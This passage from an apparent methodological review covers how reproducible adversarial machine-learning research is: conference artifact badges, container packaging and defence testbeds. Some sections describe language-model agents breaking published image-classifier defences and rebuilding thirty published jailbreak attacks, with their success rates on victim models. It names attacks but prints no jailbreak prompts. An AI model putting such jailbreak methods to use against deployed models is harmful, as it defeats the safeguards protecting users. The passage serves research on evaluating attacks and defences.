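Together, the newer checks suggest that many more authors release code than before, and that the main problem is now incomplete releases. A repository cloned in 2026 will probably contain some code, but it may lack the code that produced the paper's results table.

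### Defences against altered images

Work on defences for image classifiers is closer to attack research. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can break a large set of published defences without help. To build the set, the researchers had to find defences that still ran, and their record of that search also serves as a reproducibility study.

The researchers began with 612,495 papers, nearly everything posted to a large preprint server in ten years. A simple text classifier reduced these to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and a language model cut the list to 1,652 that might propose defences. The researchers then discarded papers without a link to code and checked the rest by hand, which left 211 that definitely proposed defences, had code, and differed enough from one another to be worth including. After spending a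 few hours on each trying to run the code, they could reproduce 46.

Only the last step, from 211 to 46, measures reproducibility, and its success rate was 22%. That's half the share of artifacts that ran in the security study, even though these researchers know the subject better than almost anyone and allowed more time. The earlier fall from 1,652 to 211 is weak evidence of how many authors release code, because the longer list included many papers that weren't about defences and the researchers dropped near-duplicates.

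The test was also fairly easy, because the benchmark only needed defences that worked well enough to attack. Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have used poor settings or simplified versions of some defences, so fewer than 46 might have given their published robust accuracy. They add that a failure does not mean the paper is wrong, since they often just couldn't assemble the right software. Old libraries and missing instructions for training a new model were leading causes of failure, though the missing instructions would matter much less if the authors had released the weights.

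The researchers got 51 working implementations from the 46 papers, because some papers propose several defences and some have more than one version of the code. They added 24 published defences that had been rewritten for a Google teaching course to be as simple and readable as possible. They then gave language-model agents the paper and code for each defence and asked the agents for altered images that would fool it.

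The agents did far better on the clean code. The final version of the paper, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), gives these results:

| Agent | Rewritten teaching defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the best agents of late 2026 would probably break more of both sets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 were nearly equal on the clean defences, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the others. This suggests that much of the difficulty of checking a defence comes from working with its code.

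Untidy code may not explain the whole gap, because the two sets contain different defences, and a defence chosen for a course may be easier to break. Agents might also have seen solutions to well-known defences during training. The researchers doubt that this mattered much, partly because giving an agent the published attack on a defence didn't noticeably improve its results. Even with these reservations, the comparison supports writing research code for other readers, since a second team faces the same tangled code as the agents did.

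### Thirty jailbreaks, rebuilt

*Jailbreak Foundry* comes closest to answering the question for attacks. Its agents reimplemented 30 published jailbreaks and compared each attack success rate with the one in the original paper. The agents had both the paper and the authors' code for 22 of the attacks, and only the paper for the other eight.

One agent turns the paper into a detailed plan, including details from the appendices. A second writes the program using a shared library that handles routine tasks such as sending requests to models. A third compares the program with the plan line by line, without running it, and sends it back for correction until nothing is missing or the limit on rounds is reached. The system then tests the attack in one setting from the paper's main results, with the same victim model, test requests and attack settings, and the same judge where practical. Three of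 the papers had used human judges, which the system replaced with the language model GPT-4o. Building an attack took 28 minutes on average.

Let $\Delta_i$ be the rebuilt ASR minus the published ASR for attack $i$, in percentage points. The paper reports

$$\frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30}\Delta_i = +0.26 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30}|\Delta_i| = 5.7$$

with individual gaps from −16 to +20. The average of +0.26 looks like almost perfect agreement, but it is so small because overshoots and undershoots cancel out. Fourteen rebuilt attacks did better than the published figure, fourteen did worse and two matched it exactly. The absolute gap is a much better guide to how far off a typical reproduction was. (Three of the listed gaps do not match the success rates beside them. Recalculating all 30 from the success rates leaves the average at +0.26 and raises the absolute gap to 5.9.)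 Eighteen of the attacks came within five points of the published ASR, and six missed it by more than ten.

A typical gap of under six points is a good result for a rebuilt jailbreak. More than half of the rebuilt success rates are even-numbered percentages, as expected from a test on 50 requests, where each request counts for two points. With 50 requests and a true success rate of 80%, the standard error is 5.7 points. The samples are not independent if both teams used the same requests, but chance could still explain a good part of the differences.

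#### How the refinement step affects the average

The average is also higher because the system tried to correct attacks that fell short of the published figures, but not those that exceeded them. When a rebuilt attack fell more than ten points short, a more thorough agent looked for the cause and patched the program. The system then reran the attack and kept the new version if its ASR was at least as high.

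Six attacks went through this step, and their average gap shrank from −16.2 to −7.6 points. This raised the average across all 30 attacks by about 1.7 points. Without the step, that average would have been roughly −1.5 instead of +0.26, and the mean absolute gap would have been around 7.5. Four attacks exceeded their papers' results by between 13 and 20 points, and nobody investigated why. Bringing those four down to their published results would have lowered the average by another two points.

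It is sensible to refine the weak attacks, because a low ASR may come from a bug, and a benchmark that includes a broken attack makes models look safer than they are. But repairing only low results pushes the average up whether or not the repairs are correct, so the +0.26 average can't show that the agents were unbiased. The fairest summary is that their first versions tended to be slightly weaker than the originals.

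A reimplemented attack that scores higher than the published number also fails to reproduce it. The largest overshoot was for SATA-MLM, which rose 20 points, from 68% to 88%. *Jailbreak Foundry* attributes this to more reliable retries in the new version, which may well be a better attack than the original but is not a faithful copy.

#### What access to the code changed

To measure the value of official code, *Jailbreak Foundry* rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the authors' code available to read. The mean ASR was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. (The five listed gains average 20.8 points, not the 19.8 that these means imply, so the details are approximate.)

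The gain is strong evidence for releasing code in one respect, because the code supplied details that papers leave out, such as default values and the exact format in which the attack expects an answer. Two complicated attacks account for about four-fifths of the total gain. One of them, GTA, improved by nearly 49 points, so anyone who tested only the text-only version would have badly underestimated the attack.

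However, the five attacks are not a random sample. They include recent attacks, an older one for comparison, and those whose rebuilt ASR most exceeded the published figure. Choosing attacks because they did unusually well with code probably exaggerates the benefit of code.

A higher ASR can also be further from the published number. The original papers reported a mean of 77.0% for these five attacks. The text-only versions averaged about ten points below that, and the versions built with code averaged about nine points above it. Subtracting the listed gains from the main results suggests that four of the five attacks were closer to the published number without the code, while GTA was much closer with it.

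The full set of 30 shows a similar pattern. The eight attacks that the agents built from text alone scored an average of 4.5 points below their published figures, while the 22 built with code scored two points above. The mean absolute gap was 5.2 points for the text-only attacks and 6.2 for the others. The two groups contain different attacks, and one has only eight, so this comparison can't settle whether code helps. It suggests that reading the code mainly helped the agents build attacks that work, and helped less with matching the exact published figures.

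These gaps are unsurprising, because the agents never ran the original programs. Had they done so with the original settings, they might have come much closer to the papers' numbers. *Jailbreak Foundry* supports the re-implementation view more than it supports releasing everything, and its results are fairly encouraging, since agents working from text alone typically came within about five points. The natural comparison would be to run the original code for all 22 attacks and report the gaps, which nobody has yet done.

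#### Faithful copies with different results

Two different programs can produce the same attack success rate by chance, so *Jailbreak Foundry* also compared the rebuilt attacks with the originals in more detail. For an attack that rewords a request up to 20 times, the original and the rebuilt version succeeded on the same two of three test requests and failed on the third. On one request, the original needed one attempt and the rebuilt version needed three.

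The researchers also compared four rebuilt attacks with the original code, scoring them on eight criteria, including the order of steps, the budget and the prompts. All four passed, with scores between 12 and 16 out of 16. ReNeLLM scored 13, yet its attack success rate (ASR) was 13.5 points higher than published. The audit found only small differences, including a fixed temperature where the original code picks a new one for each call.

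The largest shortfall was for an attack called ISA, which remained 16 points below its published result even after refinement, although its main logic already matched the authors' code. *Jailbreak Foundry* suggests the gap may come from details such as how the program formats messages and how long an answer it allows. Few authors would mention these in a paper, and a reader comparing two programs could easily overlook them.

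The choice of agent also mattered. When the researchers replaced the model that writes the plan with Kimi-K2.5, GTA's ASR dropped from 100% to 46%. With no planning step, it was 94%. A researcher who saw only the 46% result might have concluded that the original paper's figure was inflated by a factor of two. Agents make it easy to produce failed reproductions, so it would be unwise to treat each one as evidence against the original authors.

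A successful reproduction confirms a number for only one victim model. *Jailbreak Foundry* ran all 30 rebuilt attacks on ten models with the same requests and judge. The mean attack success rate was 78.8% on GPT-3.5-Turbo, 29.5% on GPT-5.1 and 9.1% on GPT-OSS-120B. One attack succeeded on every request to one model and on none to another. If the original victim model is no longer available, a second team cannot check the published figure, even with perfect code.

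### Errors that released code brings to light

Released code can also reproduce a published number that is wrong. Sabre, a defence for image classifiers that appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, is a clear example. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Carlini traced its apparent strength to a bug in the evaluation code. Fixing one line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%. Sabre's authors responded by adding a component that the original paper had not described, but the new version had another bug, and changing one more line reduced robust accuracy to below the baseline.

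A committee that ran Sabre's code as released and compared the output with the paper would probably have approved it. Olszewski and colleagues probably would have too, because their study deliberately did not examine whether the programs were correct. Drummond's complaint about reruns is therefore justified here. But the released code let Carlini find the error and demonstrate it convincingly. Someone who had re-implemented Sabre from the paper and got 0% would have faced the obvious reply that the new version was faulty.

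Weak attacks, like bugs, can inflate a defence's published figures. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. The defences' authors had tried to test them with attacks tailored to each defence, but those attacks were too weak. The thirteen were chosen as instructive examples, so they do not give a failure rate for defences in general, but Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty published defences that later work has shown to be ineffective. Rerunning the original evaluation of such a defence would reproduce the misleading number, so the useful artifact is the defended model itself, which others can attack in new ways.

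Recent large checks have found a wider range of errors. Abid lists a mistaken theorem about robustness, a program that trained its model on a different objective from the one in the paper's theory, and an evaluation that was wrong because it counted padding tokens, the filler symbols added to make texts equally long. Several authors confirmed the problems and began to correct their papers. AuditOwl reports many similar mismatches between papers and programs.

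These findings make Raff and Farris's worry about careless descriptions more plausible. But agents can now quickly compare a paper with its code, so mismatches no longer have to go undocumented for years, as word2vec's did.

Human reviewers also found that some of the falsifications agents reported in the contest were wrong. Agents had particular trouble with flawed assumptions and with effects that appear only in long experiments. In attack research, a weak or badly configured attempt looks just like a failed attack, so a report that an artifact "does not reproduce" needs the same scrutiny as the original result. Whoever makes such a report should also release their code, settings and logs.

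## Whether checking by conference committees works

Many of the faults that stop released code from running are small, such as a missing file or an unstated library version, and authors could fix them quickly if someone pointed them out soon after acceptance. In artifact evaluation, a committee separate from the one that accepts papers runs the artifacts, reports problems to the authors and awards badges. These committees probably improve the artifacts they examine, but the evidence is weaker than readers might assume from the badges, and none of it is specific to attack papers.

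### How an evaluation proceeds

USENIX Security, one of the four leading security conferences, evaluates artifacts in two stages. In the first of its two 2026 cycles, it notified authors on December 4, 2025 and gave most of them a week to submit their artifacts. In the first stage, the committee checked that everything the authors had promised was publicly available. Final papers were due on January 15. Authors who also wanted the committee to run their code could apply by January 29 for the second stage, which ended in March.

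For the second stage, USENIX's *Submission instructions* require a short appendix that states the paper's main claims, the hardware and software needed, and how to reproduce each claim. At least two committee members examine the artifact. They know who the authors are but stay anonymous, and they exchange messages with the authors for about four weeks. Several other conferences start with a "kick the tires" period of about a week, in which evaluators check that they can open everything and run a small example.

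Evaluators are supposed to help the authors succeed. The *Evaluator guide* on secartifacts, a website that hosts the procedures of several security conferences, lets authors change the artifact freely in response to comments, and the committee judges only the last version. An artifact should miss a badge only if time ran out or the authors were unresponsive or unreasonable. Evaluators needn't spend hours on a difficult bug, because they can ask the authors to fix it. The procedure therefore aims for a high pass rate, which doesn't show that the artifacts worked when first submitted.

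Evaluators have limited time. *For Reviewers*, from the computer systems conference ASPLOS, estimates 10 to 15 hours for two or three artifacts, or about five hours each. Computing time is also limited. NDSS's *Call for Artifacts* asks for experiments that take at most a day on a desktop machine with eight processor cores and 16 GB of memory, unless the authors arrange access to something better. IEEE S&P's *Artifact Evaluation Process* sets the same one-day limit, but the experiments normally run on public research computers. At both conferences, authors can submit a scaled-down version of a longer experiment if they justify it.

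Attack papers may often need scaled-down versions. Training one of the audio attacks in *SoundBreak*, for example, would take the whole day. A smaller test is also less precise. If the committee attacked 50 images instead of the hypothetical paper's 900, the standard error of a 40% success rate would rise from 1.6 percentage points to about 7.

AI agents might relieve some of the pressure on evaluators. The *Artifact Evaluation Reviewer Guide* for ACSAC 2026, an applied security conference, allows evaluators to use agents to install software, fix minor errors and reproduce results. Evaluators must verify the agents' conclusions and must not expose confidential artifacts.

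### What the badges certify

The lowest badge, Artifacts Available, certifies only that the artifacts are in a permanent public archive. USENIX's *Badges* no longer accepts GitHub as an archive, and does not require the code to work, be correct or have any documentation. To award the Artifacts Functional badge, the committee must find that the artifact runs, has adequate documentation and contains the key components described in the paper. Results Reproduced means that the committee used the artifact to obtain the paper's main results, within a tolerance.

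That tolerance can be wide. The guide on secartifacts includes a sample review of an invented system that handled 4,400 operations per second, somewhat fewer than its paper claimed, while a competing system handled 3,500. The sample reviewer still recommends the Reproduced badge, because the paper claimed only that the new system is at least as fast as the old one. By the same reasoning, if the claim was that the invented attack beats an older one, and the older one left 65% robust accuracy, a committee could award the badge after measuring 57% instead of 54%. Readers therefore can't rely on the badge when comparing the 54% with a number in another paper.

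The badges also differ between conferences. ACSAC awards them cumulatively, so an artifact can't be Reproduced without being Available. NDSS and USENIX will evaluate artifacts that the authors cannot release, so a Reproduced badge there may refer to code that nobody outside the committee can run. IEEE S&P accepts a delayed release, such as for exploits under embargo, but won't evaluate proprietary artifacts that will never become public.

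### What conferences require in 2026

USENIX requires authors to provide their artifacts when they submit a paper, or explain why they can't, and withdraws the acceptance if the files do not pass the availability check. In 2021, when evaluation was entirely optional, USENIX hoped that committees would eventually advise on which papers to accept, but preferred to move gradually. Five years later, a paper whose code is available but doesn't work keeps its acceptance and only misses out on an optional badge.

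Under ACM CCS's *Call for Papers*, reviewers receive artifacts with the paper. They may reject the paper if they can't judge a central contribution because an artifact is missing and the authors haven't convincingly justified withholding it. Accepted reasons include the danger of releasing adversarial methods prematurely. After acceptance, however, CCS only encourages authors to move the files from temporary anonymous hosting to a permanent archive.

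| Conference | Sharing in 2026 | Evaluation for badges |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Mandatory unless reviewers accept a reason for withholding | Availability check mandatory, Functional and Reproduced optional |
| ACM CCS | Mandatory for review unless justified, public release afterwards encouraged | Optional |
| NDSS | Encouraged | Optional |
| IEEE S&P | Strongly encouraged, and expected of anyone who wants a badge | Optional |

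NeurIPS and ICML evidently do not enforce anything as strict as USENIX's rule, since the checks described earlier found recent papers at both without public code. NeurIPS has instead tried a reproducibility challenge, which Olszewski and colleagues mention, that lets outsiders check its papers. The Hugging Face contest did much the same for ICML in 2026. Outsiders can check papers whose authors would never have volunteered for a badge, but they do so after publication, when authors have less reason to supply a missing file.

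For USENIX Security's first 2026 cycle, secartifacts' *Results* lists about 150 papers with the Available badge. In the optional stage, only about a third of them also earned the Functional badge, and about 30% earned the Reproduced badge. For most of these papers, the committee has confirmed only that the files exist.

Fewer than ten papers on that list have titles that mention jailbreaks, prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) or other ways of making a model misbehave. None has the Reproduced badge, and only *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* has the Functional badge. The sample is tiny, and a badge may be missing only because the authors didn't apply for it. Committees can handle attack papers, since in 2024 ACSAC gave its highest badge to *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations*.

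### Whether evaluated artifacts work better

Most artifacts that authors submit earn a badge. Olszewski and colleagues report that 38 of 40 artifacts passed at USENIX Security in 2020 and 34 of 37 in 2021, when there was a single badge. In 2022, the conference introduced the three current badges, and the committee found 107 of 114 submitted artifacts Available, 98 Functional and 65 Reproduced. Although the evaluation was designed to help authors succeed, 43% of the artifacts that year did not earn the highest badge, Reproduced. Some authors may not have asked for it.

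Committees might also help indirectly by encouraging more authors to release code. Olszewski and colleagues tested this by comparing code availability at the four leading security conferences before 2020 and from 2020 to 2022. They found no statistically significant change (p = 0.068).

This is weak evidence against committees. Only USENIX Security had one during those years, so the later period mostly covers conferences without one. The test also seems to have compared yearly averages, seven from before and three from after, which would make even a large change hard to detect. A significant increase would have been just as hard to interpret, because authors were becoming more willing to share code anyway.

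Olszewski and colleagues also tried to confirm the badges of 19 papers from USENIX Security 2022 and agreed with the committee on 15. Most disagreements arose because only committee members had permission to download something, or because software packages were missing or out of date. In one case, the committee had withheld an Available badge that the researchers would have given.

Agreement on 15 of 19 papers is encouraging, but with so few papers the long-run rate could plausibly be from 57% to 91%. The agreement rate also can't be compared with the 20% of all released artifacts that gave the claimed result, because some of these badges certified only that the files were available.

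#### Self-selection

Code from papers that had been through USENIX's committee ran more often than code from papers that hadn't, although Olszewski and colleagues had too few cases for a statistical test. This doesn't show that the committee improved anything, because authors decide whether to submit, and those whose code is already tidy and working have the most to gain from submitting and need to do the least work beforehand.

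Suppose 100 papers have released code, and the code works for half of them. Researchers submit 40 working artifacts and 20 broken ones for evaluation, and the committee changes nothing. Of the evaluated artifacts, 40 out of 60 run, or 67%. Of the others, 10 out of 40 run, or 25%. The 42-point difference comes entirely from which artifacts were submitted, though it could look like an effect of the committee's checks.

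A fairer test would compare each artifact as submitted with the version the committee finally approved. ACSAC's 2026 procedure could supply the data, because evaluators must record after the first week whether a basic example worked and what problems they had. If the conference published totals from those records with the final badges, readers could see how many broken artifacts were repaired during evaluation.

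#### Four conferences over eleven years

*Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, by Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, is the largest study of committees. It was presented in 2025 at ACM REP, a conference on reproducibility, and covers 2,009 papers from 2013 to 2023, 324 of which involved machine learning. The papers came from two conferences that set up committees in 2017, ACSAC and WiSec (wireless and mobile security), and two that had none, AsiaCCS and EuroS&P. The researchers found 579 papers with artifacts and tried to run the code under much the same rules as in their earlier study.

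They compared the evaluated artifacts at each conference with the rest. If $\hat p_1$ is the share of the $n_1$ evaluated artifacts that ran, and $\hat p_2$ is the share of the $n_2$ others, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is

$$(\hat p_1-\hat p_2)\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{\hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}{n_2}}$$

At ACSAC the interval ran from 7 to 54 percentage points in favour of evaluated artifacts. At WiSec it ran from −18 to 27, so the study found no clear difference there.

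Olszewski and colleagues think the explanation is probably how the two committees worked. ACSAC's evaluators spent a month going back and forth with authors, who could keep improving their artifacts. At WiSec, authors submitted a virtual machine, and the committee tried it and announced the result. Participation was also higher at ACSAC, where 79% of artifacts from 2017 to 2023 went through the committee, compared with 58% at WiSec.

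It is a sensible explanation, and a committee that sends back a list of bugs ought to achieve more than one that only announces a verdict. But the study doesn't establish it. The midpoints of the two intervals are 30.5 and 4.5 points, a gap of 26, and combining their uncertainties gives

$$26 \pm \sqrt{23.5^2+22.5^2}\;\approx\;26\pm 33$$

The gap could therefore be anywhere from about −7 to 59 points, so the committees may have been equally effective. WiSec papers may also depend more on special equipment such as radios and phones.

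Comparing whole conferences avoids some of the self-selection and gives weaker support for committees. Over the eleven years, 40% of ACSAC's artifacts ran, compared with 36% at EuroS&P, which had no committee. The rate was 29% at AsiaCCS and 20% at WiSec. These totals include several years before the committees existed, so they understate whatever effect the committees had. Even so, the run rates alone would not identify the two conferences that had committees.

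The badges themselves were more informative. For ACSAC and WiSec papers from 2017 to 2023, the researchers found:

| Badge | Ran | Did not run | Needed unavailable hardware or licences, or too much time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not submitted to a committee | 15% | 67% | 18% |
| Available | 21% | 42% | 37% |
| Functional | 53% | 36% | 12% |
| Reproduced | 64% | 27% | 9% |

The rates for the Available and Reproduced badges are rough, because only 20 artifacts had the Available badge and 22 the Reproduced badge, compared with 140 for the Functional badge. Self-selection may explain much of the pattern, since authors also choose which badges to apply for. Even so, the Functional badge is useful to someone who just wants code that runs, because artifacts with it were more than three times as likely to run as those whose authors had skipped the evaluation.

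Some badges were wrong by the time the researchers looked. One paper had all three, but its online files produced only supplementary figures, and an artifact marked Available had an empty repository. Other badges were too low. One paper had only a Functional badge, perhaps because its authors had never asked for the higher one, but the researchers reproduced all its claims.

#### Reusing artifacts with the highest badge

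A paper's results may still be hard to reproduce after a conference committee has reproduced them. In *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026) tried to reuse 97 artifacts with the top badge from ACSAC and PETS, a conference on privacy technology, some from 2020 and others from a recent year. About 12% were impossible to find or lacked key components. Of the complete artifacts, 27% required resources that may be hard to obtain and 22% failed to run within an hour. The researchers could reuse the remaining 43, or 44% of the 97.

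The 44% figure combines two problems. An artifact that needs an expensive machine isn't defective, and the authors may have given the committee access to one. Excluding those artifacts and the incomplete ones leaves about 62, of which 43 ran, or roughly 69%. That is close to the 64% in the 2025 study. Both studies allowed about an hour for setup, so users who spend longer would probably do better.

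The failures still matter for attack research, because researchers usually download an old attack to compare a new one with it. In *Position Paper Living Artifacts Enabling Vertical Progress in Cybersecurity Research*, Mirkovic and Balenson (2026) argue that evaluation has made artifacts better and easier to obtain but has not yet led researchers to build on each other's work. They propose "living artifacts" that run on public research computers and that other teams can extend in new versions.

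### What a badge leaves unchecked

Even a carefully awarded badge describes only one version of the artifact on the day the committee ran it, and the software the artifact depends on keeps changing. The badge also doesn't show whether the experiment was sound. The buggy evaluation of the Sabre defence could have earned every badge, and so could a paper that compared a new attack with a badly configured version of an older one.

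Conferences have responded to the first objection mainly by tightening their rules on storage and packaging. USENIX, IEEE S&P and ACSAC require permanent archives, and IEEE S&P and ACSAC also want artifacts to run on public research computers, not only on the authors' machines. These measures should reduce the number of empty repositories and forgotten dependencies, but they can't stop all the underlying software from ageing.

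The committees answer the second objection partly by leaving soundness to peer review. Both ACSAC and secartifacts tell evaluators that the programme committee has already judged the science, and that they should report any technical flaw they notice to the chairs. This is reasonable, since an evaluator with five hours can't repeat the peer review. But it works badly if the reviewers never saw the code and the evaluators assume that the reviewers have checked the method. The timing can also be a problem. At USENIX, evaluators start running code only after the final paper is due, so any wrong number they find is probably already in print.

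A good evaluation also involves more than running a script. The guide on secartifacts tells evaluators to spend most of their time auditing the artifact, and it allows a Reproduced badge only if the code does what the paper describes, even when the output matches. An evaluator who followed this advice might have noticed Sabre's bug, though the bug was in a single line and the guide doesn't require evaluators to understand every line.

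Even a perfect audit would not establish that the attack was strong enough or that the comparison was fair. The CCS rules for 2026 rightly leave those judgements to reviewers, who have access to the code. The rules also require papers on the security of machine learning to describe the attacker, show that the attack is practical and works on more than one model, and tie the evaluation to that threat model. Before a paper is accepted, while its authors still have a strong reason to correct it, a reviewer could use the artifact to check whether an older attack was given a fair number of steps. However, CCS does not require reviewers to run anything, and many of them will have several other papers to read.

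## What a container preserves and what it does not

Authors can ship a container image to keep an artifact running after a committee has awarded its badge. An archived image does this well and a Dockerfile alone does it badly, but neither can prevent changes in the hardware or any remote service that a test relies on. Nobody seems to have studied containers for attack papers specifically, so most of the evidence comes from general software, defences and ordinary language-model tests.

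### A containerised test from start to finish

The invented paper from the first section attacked a classifier on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and reported 54% robust accuracy. Its authors could package the test with this Dockerfile:

```
FROM python:3.12-slim@sha256:<digest of the base image>
WORKDIR /app
COPY requirements.txt ./
RUN pip install --require-hashes -r requirements.txt
COPY evaluate.py settings.json weights.sha256 ./
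CMD sha256sum --check weights.sha256 && \
    python evaluate.py --data /data --output /output
```

The digest in the first line, also called a hash, is a fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file's contents. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different digest.

| Line | What it fixes |
|---|---|
| `FROM` | The operating system's files and the version of Python. The label `3.12-slim` can move to a newer build at any time, but the digest always refers to the same one |
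| `WORKDIR` | The folder in which the later commands run |
| `COPY requirements.txt` and `RUN pip install` | Every Python package, including those that other packages need. The list gives an exact version and hash for each, and the installer stops if a download doesn't match |
| `COPY evaluate.py …` | The attack code, the judge, the settings and the expected hash of the victim's weights |
| `CMD` | The order of work. The test starts only if the weights match their hash |

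The settings file holds the perturbation limit, the number of steps and starting points, the random seed and the list of test images. In this setup, the weights stay outside the container image, which keeps the container image small and lets several experiments share one copy of the weights. Authors who worry that the two files will get separated can copy the weights into the container image instead.

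A second team then runs the whole test with one command:

```
docker run --rm --gpus all --network none \
  -v "$PWD/data:/data:ro" \
  -v "$PWD/weights:/weights:ro" \
  -v "$PWD/output:/output" \
  example-team/robustness-test@sha256:<digest of the finished image>
```

Each `-v` mounts a folder from the user's computer, making it visible inside the container. The test can read the images and weights but can write only to the output folder. Cutting off the network is a useful precaution because a program that has an unnoticed dependency on a download will fail while the authors are still testing it, rather than five years later when the download has disappeared.

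The program `evaluate.py` counts the images that the classifier gets right, runs the attack, applies the judge, prints the paper's table and writes a results file with one entry per image. If the second team gets 53.8% instead of 54%, it can use those entries to see which images had different results. The file should also record the GPU model and driver version, since the container can't control either.

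Deutsch and Roth (2022) present *Repro*, a library that wraps code from more than 30 language-processing papers in containers. They recommend that authors include example inputs with expected outputs. Ten images with known results, for example, would let a new user check the installation before starting the full run.

Of the eight things that determine an attack result, this package fixes seven. The exception is the hardware.

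### Competitions and testbeds

Contest organisers have to run strangers' attacks on strangers' models, and containers make that practical. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) sets out the rules for a contest at that year's NeurIPS conference. Participants would submit a model or an attack as a Docker image, or as a code repository from which the organisers could build one. The organisers would run one model and one attack at a time on an isolated network, where the attack could send images to the model and see its decisions but not its weights.

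This arrangement enforced the threat model as well as the software. After 1,000 queries about one test image, an attack would get only error messages, so a contestant's code couldn't accidentally exceed the stated budget the way a paper's code can.

The time limits are harder to carry over to another machine. Attacks had 900 seconds for ten images on a K80 GPU, and models had 40 milliseconds per image. At the slowest permitted speed, the 10,000 queries for ten images would take 400 of the 900 seconds. The same limits would allow far more computation on a modern GPU, so a rerun on one would be a somewhat different contest.

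The contest scored the size of the change instead of a success rate. If $S$ is the set of test images, $A_5$ the five best attacks, and $\hat{s}_a$ the altered version of image $s$ that attack $a$ found against model $m$, then

$$\text{score}(m)=\operatorname*{median}_{s\in S}\;\min_{a\in A_5}\;\lVert s-\hat{s}_a\rVert_2$$

For each image, the minimum comes from the attack that needed the smallest change, so a model gets no credit for resisting weaker attacks. Under the rules, an attack that crashed was assigned the distance to a plain grey image, and a model that crashed on a valid image counted as fooled.

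Classifiers had to give the same answer every time they saw the same image, and they could not remember earlier images. This made results much easier to repeat, but it ruled out defences that add fresh random noise, some of which might be worth testing. Participants had to release their code to enter the final round, and the organisers planned to publish the 500 secret test images afterwards. Outsiders would then have had nearly everything they needed to repeat the evaluation, except the K80 GPUs.

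#### Armory

Armory is a similar testbed for everyday research on defences. *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception*, a page from DARPA, the US military's research agency, lists it among the tools from a programme involving Two Six Technologies, IBM, Google Research and others. Users describe an evaluation in a configuration file, and `armory run` starts the containers and runs the evaluation. Every attack and defence follows the conventions of IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, so a researcher can swap one attack for another without rewriting the experiment.

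Two Six Labs' *Adversarial Robustness Test Bed* documents an early version of the test bed, in which the container mounted the user's current folder and ran whichever evaluation script the configuration file named. Two people with the same image could therefore run different tests, so a second team needed the script and the configuration file as well as the image to repeat a result.

Two Six Labs reworked the original Armory into a more flexible package, armory-library, and directs anyone outside the DARPA programme to the new package. As of September 2025, Two Six Labs had not added any code to the original since January 2024.

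#### Dioptra

NIST is still developing its own testbed, Dioptra. According to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*, open development began in 2022, and Dioptra was in alpha until July 26, 2024. NIST's *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (June 2026) presented it as a working platform with a web interface and a Python client. Current work includes using it to train and test a model that classifies errors in genetic data.

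A container image does not record the history of an experiment's inputs and outputs. Researchers may run the same image forty times with different settings before choosing a number for the paper, and the image won't show which run produced it. Dioptra does keep this history. It queues experiments, sends each one to a container with TensorFlow, PyTorch or custom software, and automatically records all inputs and outputs along with snapshots of the experiment's components.

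The example attacks NIST listed are mostly well-known ones on image classifiers, such as small pixel changes and printed patches. None is a jailbreak, so a group that studies language models would probably have to write its own plugins, which Dioptra allows.

### Landseer

*Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes a testbed for studying the effects of applying several defences to the same model. The defences cover privacy, fairness and proof of ownership as well as robustness. Anyone who builds a harness for attacks faces the same practical problem of making programs by different authors, written for different versions of Python and GPU software, work on the same data.

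Landseer gives each defence its own container image, and every image sees the same three folders:

- `/data` holds the results of all the earlier steps.
- `/config` describes the model's architecture and the dataset.
- `/output` is where the program writes its own result.

Suppose one defence removes suspicious training images and another trains a more robust classifier. The first reads the training set from `/data` and writes a cleaned set to `/output`. Landseer mounts that cleaned set as `/data` for the second, which trains on it and writes a model to its own `/output`. Neither program depends on the other's code. The container images run under Docker or Apptainer, an alternative for shared research computers with tighter restrictions.

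Some programs need a small wrapper to fit this scheme. One defence produced a list of ones and zeros showing which examples it classified as outliers, but the next program could not use this list. Sharma and colleagues added a step that deletes those examples and passes on the rest.

Landseer also saves time by computing a hash from each step's program, settings and inputs, and reusing the result if it has already run an identical step. This saves a lot of time because many of the more than 700 combinations of defences start the same way. But a single unlucky training run can affect every combination that builds on it. Landseer lets users guard against this by repeating the experiments with different seeds.

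#### From 35 papers to 11 working defences

Sharma and colleagues started with 35 papers and tried to get the defences into this form.

| Stage | Papers left | What happened to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Selected papers | 35 | |
| Public code | 24 | 11 had none |
| Within scope | 20 | 4 worked on tables of data, not images |
| Replicated | 14 | 6 had bugs that the researchers couldn't get past |
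| Added to Landseer | 11 | |

Replication here meant getting within 3% of the published result. The researchers allowed small repairs, such as updating an outdated library, and checked that these didn't alter the results. A program could pass this test and still be hard to combine with others, for example if it reported a final score but saved nothing another program could use.

Sharma and colleagues compare their replication rate of about 40% with the 20% that Olszewski and colleagues found in security research, but the 40% is 14 out of all 35 papers, while the 20% covers only papers with released code. Among papers with released code, Landseer's rate is 14 out of 20, or 70%, compared with 20%. Among all papers, the rates are 40% and 8%, so the gap is larger than the original comparison suggests. Some of it probably comes from the repairs and from choosing prominent defences, and with so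 few papers the 70% is only a rough estimate.

The researchers managed to containerise every defence they tried, although some took more work than others. Missing code and bugs ruled out 17 of the 35 papers, and a container can't fix either problem. Containers would have helped mainly with outdated libraries, which the researchers could often fix anyway.

#### What the combinations showed

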